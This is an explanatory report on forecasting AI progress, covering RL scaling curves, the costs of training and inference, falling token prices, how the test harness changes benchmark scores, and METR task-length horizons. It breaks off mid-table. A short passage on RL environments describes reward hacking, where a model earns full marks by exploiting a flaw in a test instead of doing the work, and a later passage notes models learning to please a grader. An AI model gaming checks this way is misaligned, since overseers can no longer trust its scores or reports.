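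The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a plateau as saturation, meaning that RL has reinforced nearly all the success the base model was capable of on the task and further training mostly wastes money. That may well be right for the small runs the guide covers. But a rounding error in the last layer can also cause a plateau, and fixing the arithmetic removes it. A ceiling fitted to one run applies only to that recipe, model and set of problems.

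### Straight line or S-curve

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reports that both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data grow log-linearly with the number of RL steps, without levelling off. For the larger chess models, by contrast, pass@16 stayed nearly flat. Meta interprets the rise in pass@16 as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing variety.

The log-linear claim applies only to tasks the model trained on. Meta describes the improvement on other tasks as smooth and predictable, which could mean a straight line or a gentle curve. Steps are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a step uses more compute when the model writes longer attempts, and the length of Muse Spark's attempts changed during training. Meta penalised long thinking, and on some tests the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens,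 and then lengthened its answers again.

A straight line and a sigmoid can both fit the data for a while, because the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight. In the invented example, the pass rate rises from 34% at 300 GPU-hours to 65% at 3,000. With compute on a log scale, a straight line through those points reaches 96% at 30,000 GPU-hours, while the sigmoid reaches 78%.

Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming tasks, then fitted a sigmoid and a straight line to each run's scores up to step 200. The fits were almost equally good. On AIME 2024, the maths-only run had an R² of 0.981 for the sigmoid and 0.982 for the straight line. They then continued both runs to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The run with programming tasks levelled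 off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. A forecaster could not have predicted this difference from the earlier fits.

Predictions were also less reliable outside mathematics. Scores on the maths benchmarks followed the fitted curves, but programming and planning scores varied much more. The test was harder than the ScaleRL study's because the benchmarks came from outside the training collection.

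The fitted ceilings are even less reliable than the curves. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the run with programming tasks had a fitted ceiling of 48.5% when Cheng's team measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in steps, even though the model and the scores were the same. The team warns against treating such values as long-run limits. A forecast that depends on one deserves little trust unless the run's scores have visibly levelled off.

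The choice of measure also affects whether gains appear to slow. A pass rate can't go above 100%, so its curve must eventually flatten even if the model keeps getting better at harder problems. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers RL outside language models, found that the average reward per episode did not change smoothly with compute, but that an Elo score, the type of rating used in chess, rose log-linearly and could be extrapolated across a hundredfold increase in compute. A benchmark score that has stopped rising may therefore reflect a shortage of hard questions.

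### Ord's case that cheap growth was ending

Even if gains from reinforcement learning (RL) follow a straight line, sustaining them may be too expensive. In October 2025 Ord argued that RL compute improves performance remarkably little, and that developers had not noticed how much compute the gains required because they had started from almost none.

Ord's main evidence is OpenAI's o1 chart, which he also used in his scaling paradox. It has one panel for RL compute and one for inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from both compute axes, so Ord inferred that each covers about a 100-fold increase. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. By this estimate, RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold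 to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

The estimate depends heavily on the inferred axis. If the RL panel covered only a 30-fold range of compute, the accuracies Ord read off would imply that going from 20% to 80% takes about 500 times the compute. But in a second chart, from OpenAI's launch video for o3, Ord reads a rise from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which supports the larger figure. Ord also compares finished models. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it, as the rule predicts. A similar gap between o3 and GPT-5 would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but Ord assumes that increase.

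To compare RL with pretraining, he also uses estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Achieving the gain of one GPT generation, which took 100 times more pretraining compute, would therefore take about a million times more RL compute if it came from RL alone. This figure is much less reliable than the first one because it is the product of several rough conversions, each based on different models and tests.

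The cost argument needs no charts, only arithmetic. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and raises RL compute tenfold each time.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Total compared with the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

When RL uses a hundredth as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by 9%. When the two use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by almost ten. Based on a chart from the launch of Grok 4, Ord thought xAI had reached parity by July 2025. He thought the other leading companies were close, and expected perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL after GPT-5 before further increases would require nearly proportional growth in total compute.

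Ord concluded that further progress from compute would have to come mainly from inference, whose cost recurs with every use. The strongest part of his case is that reinforcement learning started from a small base, because a company can raise its reinforcement learning compute from 1% to 100% of its pretraining compute only once.

### What could offset the cost

A few months before Ord, Ryan Greenblatt was more optimistic about RL in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. He guessed performance on tasks such as agentic software engineering would keep rising log-linearly for at least another two or three tenfold increases in RL compute. He also thought companies already had enough hardware for about 30 times o3's RL compute, and that progress might slow once RL had caught up with the compute available.

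Like Greenblatt, Ord assumes a straight line in his price comparison, and both expected the easy growth to run out. They disagree more about where that growth started. Greenblatt guessed that o3's RL run had used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, while Ord's illustration for the same model put RL compute at a tenth of pretraining compute. If Greenblatt was right, much of the one-off gain had already been used up by early 2025.

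Ord's and Greenblatt's figures also allow a rough estimate of the slowdown. On Ord's reading, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 16 points on AIME. Greenblatt expected total training compute to grow about 3.5-fold a year. If growth in RL compute slowed from tenfold a year to that rate, its contribution would drop from about 16 points a year to about 9. Progress from RL would then continue linearly at the lower pace for as long as budgets kept growing at that rate and the test had room for higher scores.

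Better training recipes can offset some of this. Ord's slopes come from one company's methods in 2024 and 2025, and Khatri and colleagues raised the performance ceiling by nine points by changing the numerical precision. Finding such improvements takes researchers and experiments, but developers can then reuse them in later runs.

Stronger base models help in a different way. Shen and colleagues pretrained their chess models at sizes from five million to a billion parameters, then ran RL from different stages of pretraining. Their results follow

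R = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log10 C − log10 Cref),

where R is the success rate on puzzles, L the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the RL compute and Cref a fixed reference amount. A lower pretraining loss gives a higher score at any given amount of RL. More pretraining tokens also make the line steeper, so each tenfold increase in RL adds more points. When the authors pretrained a one-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and stopped at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, they found the same pattern.

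This weakens Ord's estimate of what RL can deliver, because his slopes would rise as base models improved. But the chess experiments support him on cost. The best share of compute for RL grew with the budget, from about 20% to 28% across the range of model sizes in the extrapolation. A developer who has reached such a share gets the best results by increasing pretraining and RL together, which means bearing nearly the full cost of scaling both. The chess models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, so the percentages may not carry over.

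Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* report gives one of the few public cost figures for a large recent model. The company spent $2.6 million on RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash. During training, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and Flash's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. The report describes the scores as rising steadily with cumulative cost.

Pro's RL probably still costs less than its pretraining. The model has 42 billion active parameters (the part of the network that works on any one token) and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, which took about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. If a GPU costs $2 an hour and sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, that is roughly $10 million, or four times the RL bill. On these rough assumptions, increasing RL tenfold would raise Xiaomi's combined bill to about three times its present level. The period when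 RL is cheap to scale ends at different times for different companies.

At the frontier, the ECI shows no slowdown since Ord wrote. The best score rose by 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and by another 24 over a similar length of time to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That counts against any forecast of an early general slowdown, but we can't tell from it whether Ord was right about RL, because pretraining, inference and better methods all contributed to those scores, and he had expected inference to take over. Anthropic's speed-up, which METR did not attribute to faster growth in training compute, points more towards better methods.

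### The supply of tasks

More RL compute is useful only if the model has tasks to practise on, which developers call environments. A programming environment might consist of a body of code, a request for a change, the tools to make it, and tests that the model can't see. In May 2025 Greenblatt believed that the number of useful environments, rather than compute, was limiting RL, although companies were quickly adding more.

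Environments also become less useful during training, because a model learns nothing more from a problem it always solves. The ScaleRL recipe permanently drops a problem once the model succeeds in 90% of its attempts. Dropping easy problems raised the performance ceiling in the team's tests, but it leaves fewer problems to train on as the model improves. Cheng's maths-only run went through its 48,000 problems about twice by step 200 and nearly four times by step 350. Problems are easy to reuse, but a model that already solves them reliably needs harder ones.

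How fast the supply of RL environments can grow depends on who or what makes them, which Redwood Research lists as an open question. If experts have to build each one by hand, RL will grow only as fast as a labour-intensive industry. If programs or AI models can generate them, the supply can grow with compute. Models could also learn from results during deployment, which would add to the supply. Xiaomi gets extra variety by running its tasks under different agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, and reports that varying both task and harness helps the model generalise. It has also published a set of environments that smaller developers can use as a starting point.

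RL environments also need sound scoring. A model can earn full marks by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the work (reward hacking), and RL will reinforce this like any other success. A large batch of new environments with weak tests may therefore be less useful than a small batch with good tests, and checking environments takes some of the same scarce expertise as building them.

### Tasks without an answer key

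Most of the curves above come from mathematics and programming. How much they matter for AI progress in general depends on whether the gains carry over to other work. Cheng's team trained two models on the same maths problems and tested a range of other skills before and after. The table gives both sets of scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
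| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Qwen and Gemma, a Google model, both improved at mathematics, but in planning, science and tool use they moved in opposite directions. The comparison is imperfect because Gemma had already been through instruction training and Qwen had not. It still shows that practice in mathematics doesn't always make a model better at everything.

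Cheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to the strategies that RL strengthens. Training on mathematics makes a model favour approaches that solve maths problems, and performance on other tasks improves or declines depending on whether they need the same approaches. In one tool-use question, the model had to request five facts about axolotls. Before training, Qwen made one correct request and stopped. After training, it made the same request, but then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated its calls. It failed because it kept working at length, a habit that helps with hard proofs.

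All the tests in that table have definite answers, but much professional work doesn't. For such work, developers can either hope that gains from verifiable tasks transfer or find another way to score answers. Meta worked with over 1,000 physicians to prepare training data on health questions, which provides expert judgement but is hard to expand tenfold. Xiaomi relies on its grading model, and claims gains on less verifiable tasks such as web development as RL compute increases. Its evidence includes a rising score on MiMo Visual Coding, the company's own benchmark.

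Progress of that kind should be possible wherever judging a result is easier than producing it, and comparing 16 web pages is easier than building them. But the model learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, including longer or more polished work if the grader favours it, and a benchmark with a similar grader would count this as improvement. Judgments by people outside the company are a safer guide. Naam found slower progress on work inside OpenAI. That finding covers only four months, but it is a reason not to extend the curves for maths and code to office work in general.

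## Longer reasoning at run time and what it costs

A finished model often gives better answers when it can compute for longer on each question. Ord reads the o1 chart as showing that multiplying this inference compute raises scores more than multiplying RL compute by the same factor. The gains from inference and from RL also depend on each other. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that RL makes harder tasks possible largely because it trains models to make good use of longer outputs. Part of the cost of RL progress therefore arises each time someone uses the model.

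### Where extra compute stops helping

The simplest method is a longer chain of reasoning, which gives the model more chances to notice a mistake. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a coding agent given only the raw text of a bug report fixed one bug 47% of the time at low thinking effort and 99% of the time at both high and maximum effort. Better-structured descriptions of the same bug worked as well as extra thinking, with an overall success rate of 99.6%.

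On harder tasks the gains last longer, but they still run out. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord uses a METR chart of the longest tasks that agents complete at each level of spending. A human engineer costs about eight times as much for a task eight times as long, but every AI agent's curve flattens as spending rises. Ord places the "saturation point" at the spending level where 10% more money extends the task length by only 1%.

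A developer can also run the model many times and keep one answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 10%, that is 65% with ten attempts and over 99% with fifty. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The gains can still be large, as Qwen3-14B's results with 1,024 attempts per problem showed.

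These figures apply only if there is a way to recognise the right answer, such as a proof checker or a good set of software tests. Without one, picking an attempt at random succeeds 10% of the time, however many attempts there are. Taking the most common answer becomes more reliable with more attempts only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong answer, for example 30% of the time against 20%. If those percentages are swapped, more attempts make the vote more likely to choose the wrong answer.

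An imperfect checker imposes a ceiling too. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p/(p + (1 − p)f).

With f = 5%, 95% of accepted answers are right when the model succeeds half the time, but only 17% are right when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Running ten thousand attempts instead of a hundred produces more accepted answers, but the share that are right stays at 17%. Accepted answers are therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where repeated attempts would be most useful.

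Several agents can work together, either by dividing a job or by checking one another. Dividing a job works well when its parts are independent, as in searching many documents. If a fifth of the job must be done in sequence, adding agents can't cut the total time below a fifth of the original. Each agent also has to read the shared background. In the coding tasks above, cached input (text the model has already processed and rereads at each step) made up 90% to 94% of the tokens even for a single agent. Checking works best when the checker makes different mistakes from the worker, so agreement between copies of one model is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

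### Paying once or paying every time

A developer can spread the cost of a training run over everyone who uses the model, but not the cost of inference. For this reason, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that inference can only grow so far before AI becomes too expensive to be useful.

Suppose a $30 million training run would improve answers as much as spending three cents more on inference per answer. The training run costs less overall if the model will give more than a billion answers, and the extra inference costs less if it will give fewer. Extra inference also has the advantage that users can pay for it only on hard questions.

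Falling token prices reduce the recurring cost, but not always by enough to offset the extra tokens. In the invented example below, a new capability needs 30 times as many tokens as the old one, and token prices fall tenfold in a year.

| | Tokens per task | Price per million tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old capability, at the start | 10,000 | $10 | $0.10 |
| New capability, at launch | 300,000 | $10 | $3.00 |
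| New capability, a year later | 300,000 | $1 | $0.30 |
| Old capability, a year later | 10,000 | $1 | $0.01 |

After a year, the new capability costs a tenth of its launch price but still three times what the old one cost at the start. If the next capability again needs 30 times as many tokens, it will launch at $9. The cost of a fixed level of performance therefore falls tenfold a year, while the cost of the best available performance triples.

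### What has happened to prices

Both trends appear in real data. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest token prices available at the time, taken from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how the cost of running the benchmark changed over time for models with the same score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

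At a fixed score, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5), and 11.7-fold on AIME (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it rests on only 13 data points, and its interval of 0.7 to 32 is compatible with no fall. The rate also depended heavily on the score. On GPQA-Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

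Some of this came from cheaper hardware and tougher competition. To remove those effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and run, whose prices should stay close to the cost of computing, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left an improvement of about threefold per year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

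Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, as the models became larger and reasoned for longer. Holding the cost of a run fixed cut the estimated rate of progress on GPQA-Diamond by about half, but had a much smaller effect on the other two benchmarks. Each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders, so the direction of the cost trend is more reliable than its exact pace.

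*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a later Epoch AI report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, finds an even faster fall. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they took the cheapest model able to reach each score on five benchmarks and accounted for the number of tokens it used. Costs fell about 47% a quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of a question at a fixed GPQA-Diamond score dropped from $0.30 to $0.0004 in under 18 months. The fall averaged 66% a quarter just after a model first reached a given score and 32% two years later. Over a year, those rates would cut costs about 75-fold and 5-fold, so a forecast based on the first months would be far too optimistic.

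These studies assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, which few real customers do. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead relates the posted prices of hundreds of models across the market to their estimated capability, then measures how the price at constant capability changes from month to month. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price per token fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). This is a 1.7-fold fall, much smaller than Gundlach's 5-fold or 12-fold.

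The yearly rate of decline depends heavily on the period measured. Half of the decline in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano appeared. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Starting the series one month later reduces the yearly fall to 35%.

For most users, the price of a completed task matters more than the price of a token, but whether Zhu's estimates show the task price rising or falling depends on the starting month. They imply a rise of 36% a year from April 2025, a rise of 120% from September 2025 and a fall of 38% from March 2026. The estimation method differs between the three series, and all the intervals include zero. The data are weak because Zhu had only one count of each model's tokens per task, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. Zhu claimed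 a fall in the price per task in the first version of the paper, from August 2026, but withdrew that claim in November. The paper doesn't contradict Emberson and Roodman, since its task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models on their list of cheapest options.

Zhu also found that six of the ten benchmarks linking older and newer models on the capability scale showed signs that models might have trained on the questions. Leaving these benchmarks out barely changed the ranking of the models (the correlation was 0.998), but in one version of the analysis it cut the estimated yearly price fall from 59% to 32%. The scale therefore ranked the models reliably but did not reliably measure the distances between them, which forecasts in ECI points per year also depend on.

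### How long the burden lasts

Ord worries that the best AI agents may be getting more expensive relative to people. He calculates an hourly rate by dividing the cost of a task by the time a human would need for it. On METR's chart, a human engineer costs about $120 an hour. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest point but $13 where its curve began to flatten. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour at the limit of its ability, where it failed half the time.

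Models that could do longer tasks tended to have higher hourly rates, so Ord expects practical use to lag further and further behind the headline trend. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covers few models, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates, which may make those models look several times more expensive than they are.

Dividing cost by human time matters because, as Redwood Research points out, an AI may use more compute simply because it is doing a larger task. A ten-hour job that costs ten times as much as a one-hour job is equally good value. Redwood thinks most recent progress probably does not come from unsustainable growth in inference.

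Epoch AI accepts that the first users of a new capability may pay a lot, but disputes that the cost will stay high. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 the small reasoning model o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but over eight months that is still a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch puts the general trend very roughly at 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It also cautions that very small models may never become good general agents, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones can do better on benchmarks than in real use.

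Ord and Epoch disagree less than they seem to, because Ord priced the best models available at launch, while Epoch tracked the price of a fixed level of performance afterwards. The two trends together determine how long a buyer has to wait for a new capability. Suppose a capability launches at r times what a buyer can pay, and its cost then falls tenfold a year. The buyer can afford it after log10(r) years, which is one year if r is 10. If r triples with each year's new capabilities, the wait grows by almost half a year every year, and what the buyer can afford improves at about two-thirds of the frontier's pace. If r instead rises 18-fold a year and costs fall fivefold, what the buyer can afford improves at little more than a third of the frontier's pace.

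This calculation assumes a fixed budget per task. If new capabilities cost three times as much because the tasks are three times as long, a buyer's budget should grow too, and the wait need not lengthen. In either case, if the trend at the frontier is a straight line, the buyer's trend is too, but its slope depends on whether Ord is right about hourly rates.

### Two scores on the same day

A benchmark score also depends on the harness that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on its launch day in September 2026.

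The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives models from every company the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. The table lists the score and the cost of the whole run at each level of reasoning effort.

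| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Changing the harness affected scores more than changing the reasoning effort did. With no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. More reasoning per move usually lowered the total cost of a run, probably because a model that plans well wastes fewer moves.

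Both scores are valid, but they shouldn't be mixed. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and the Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer can get from the model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. Those scores differ by 92 points, but the gain within the same harness was 55 points. OpenAI had already shown in July that the older model's score tripled when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

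### What to record beside a score

A forecaster who wants to compare scores over time should record the inference budget, the harness and the cost per task. The budget includes the effort setting, any token limit, the number of attempts and the method for choosing among them. A score from the best of 64 attempts means little unless the reader knows whether the selector could see the answer key. The harness record should list the available tools and what information the model could carry from one step to the next.

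The cost per task should come with a date and separate counts of fresh input, cached input and output tokens, because the prices of these tokens differ so much. In the coding tasks in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, output made up less than 4% of the tokens but at least half of the cost. With separate counts, a forecaster can recalculate the cost whenever prices change. With new counts each month, the forecaster can also see whether models have started to use fewer tokens for the same work.

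## How small accuracy gains become much longer tasks

Most of the benchmarks covered so far score each question separately. But much paid work involves many steps that depend on one another, so an agent that gets nearly every step right can still fail most long jobs. For the same reason, a small improvement in reliability per step can let the agent finish much longer jobs.

### From steps to tasks

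Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability p^n. Setting p^n equal to a required success rate s gives the longest task it can do at that rate:

n = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
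| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

From each row of the table to the next, accuracy per step rises by 9 points, then 0.9, then 0.09. Tasks still get about ten times longer each time, because their length depends on the error rate, which falls to a tenth with each row. A developer who moved down one row a year would see declining gains in accuracy per step but exponential growth in task length.

The formula doesn't imply that errors will keep falling at that rate. In the refitted Chinchilla law, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above its floor. If errors per step fell equally slowly and compute grew fivefold a year, tasks would get only about a third longer each year. The error rate might also have a floor. If one step in a thousand failed for a reason that better training couldn't fix, such as an ambiguous instruction, the 50% length would never exceed 693 steps.

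The derivation also assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake, but a coding agent can run its program, see it crash and try again. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step notices and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and its 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693. It would gain the same amount by making a tenth as many errors and fixing none.

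Errors are also not independent in practice, because some tasks are harder than others at every step. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of steps in half its tasks and on 1.9% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1% per step, but it completes 25% of 690-step tasks, compared with 0.1% for an agent that fails on 1% of steps in every task. Nearly all of its successes come from the easier half. Someone who saw only the overall success rate might think the agent was good at recovering from errors, although it never recovers from any.

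### A test with nothing to plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models carry out long tasks when they already have the plan and all the facts. Each model received a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning first.

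All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although a benchmark with only one step would have shown almost no benefit from the extra size.

A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have reached 69 turns, so accuracy must have fallen during the task. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the whole history was correct, which suggests that long inputs cause some of the decline. It fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers call this effect of errors self-conditioning, and they attribute it to a model trained to continue text also continuing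 a pattern of mistakes.

Larger models were just as prone to self-conditioning, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes. Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could complete in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100. By the formula, a 50% chance of completing 2,100 steps means about one error in 3,000 steps.

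The experiment shows that models can complete much longer tasks even when their scores on short questions barely improve. It doesn't establish how these gains grow with model size, because it included at most four sizes from any one family, and the team chose not to fit a scaling law for that reason. The task is also artificial. An agent with a programming tool would add up the numbers in one line of code, and the hard parts of most real projects include deciding what to do. Sinha and colleagues argue that further investment in scaling could pay off if an agent's economic value depends on the length of the tasks it completes. That condition is far from certain, since it assumes long tasks are worth what a person would charge for the time.

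### Does an agent have a half-life?

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured tasks by the number of minutes a human would take. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Its success rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

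Ord compared this curve with METR's data from 2025 and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one fewer parameter. He called for a formal statistical test. The curve predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be 32% of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. If horizons doubled every seven months, as METR then estimated, agents would need another four years to do at 99% reliability what they could already do half the time.

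Human testers did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6.25%, a slip that understates the contrast.) Perhaps people are better at correcting their mistakes. But the human curve combined testers of different ability, and Ord pointed out that such a mixture would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant failure rate.

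Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), in which s sets the time scale and κ the shape. A κ of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a lower κ means that failure becomes less likely per minute as the task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord has since accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents probably don't have a half-life. The table shows how much the shape matters.

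| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Success if κ = 1 | Success if κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One-eighth | 92% | 82% |
| Half | 71% | 63% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 9% |

With κ at 0.6, the agent does better on very long tasks but worse on short ones. Its 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of its 50% horizon, and the wait for 99% reliability grows from four years to six.

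Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the fitted curve can't support Ord's new conclusion either. A set of tasks that each have a constant failure rate, some high and some low, can produce exactly the same curve as tasks on which the failure rate falls. This is the mixture problem from the 690-step example, which Ord had raised in a 2025 footnote.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish between the explanations. If each task has a constant failure rate, which may vary between tasks but doesn't depend on their length, an agent should succeed twice in a row at two-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once at four-hour tasks. In METR's data, repeated successes are more common than this predicts. Zhao cites an analysis in which the horizon for four successes out of four was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas a constant failure rate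 would make it four times shorter.

Under Zhao's assumptions, which the data can't verify, this is evidence against a failure rate that falls during a task, and for the five frontier models in METR's first data release, it suggests that the rate rises. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The results could also mean that human time is an imprecise measure of difficulty, so an agent can do some two-hour tasks every time and others never. On most tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed, which fits that explanation well.

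Why these agents fail affects how companies can use them. If an agent fails at random, a company can run it again and keep the attempt that passes its checks. If the agent reliably does some tasks and reliably fails others, rerunning it adds little, but the company can learn which tasks to give it and need not wait years for 99% reliability on those. METR's data point more towards the second case.

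### METR's series and its limits

METR's chart of time horizons has become a standard basis for forecasts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR explained that it focused on task length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

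METR's original suite combined two existing collections of tasks with 66 new shorter ones, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes. The logistic curve that METR fits for each model can be written as

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness. METR then plots the logarithm of h against release date and draws a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

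| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

These figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, the larger task suite that METR introduced in January 2026. On the original suite, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 earlier models, and the new values generally lay within the old confidence intervals. That is reassuring about the trend, but GPT-5's estimate rose by more than half, which shows how wide the intervals are.

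The doubling time depends heavily on where the line starts. The table gives METR's estimates from January 2026 and projects each one forward from a 12-hour horizon.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
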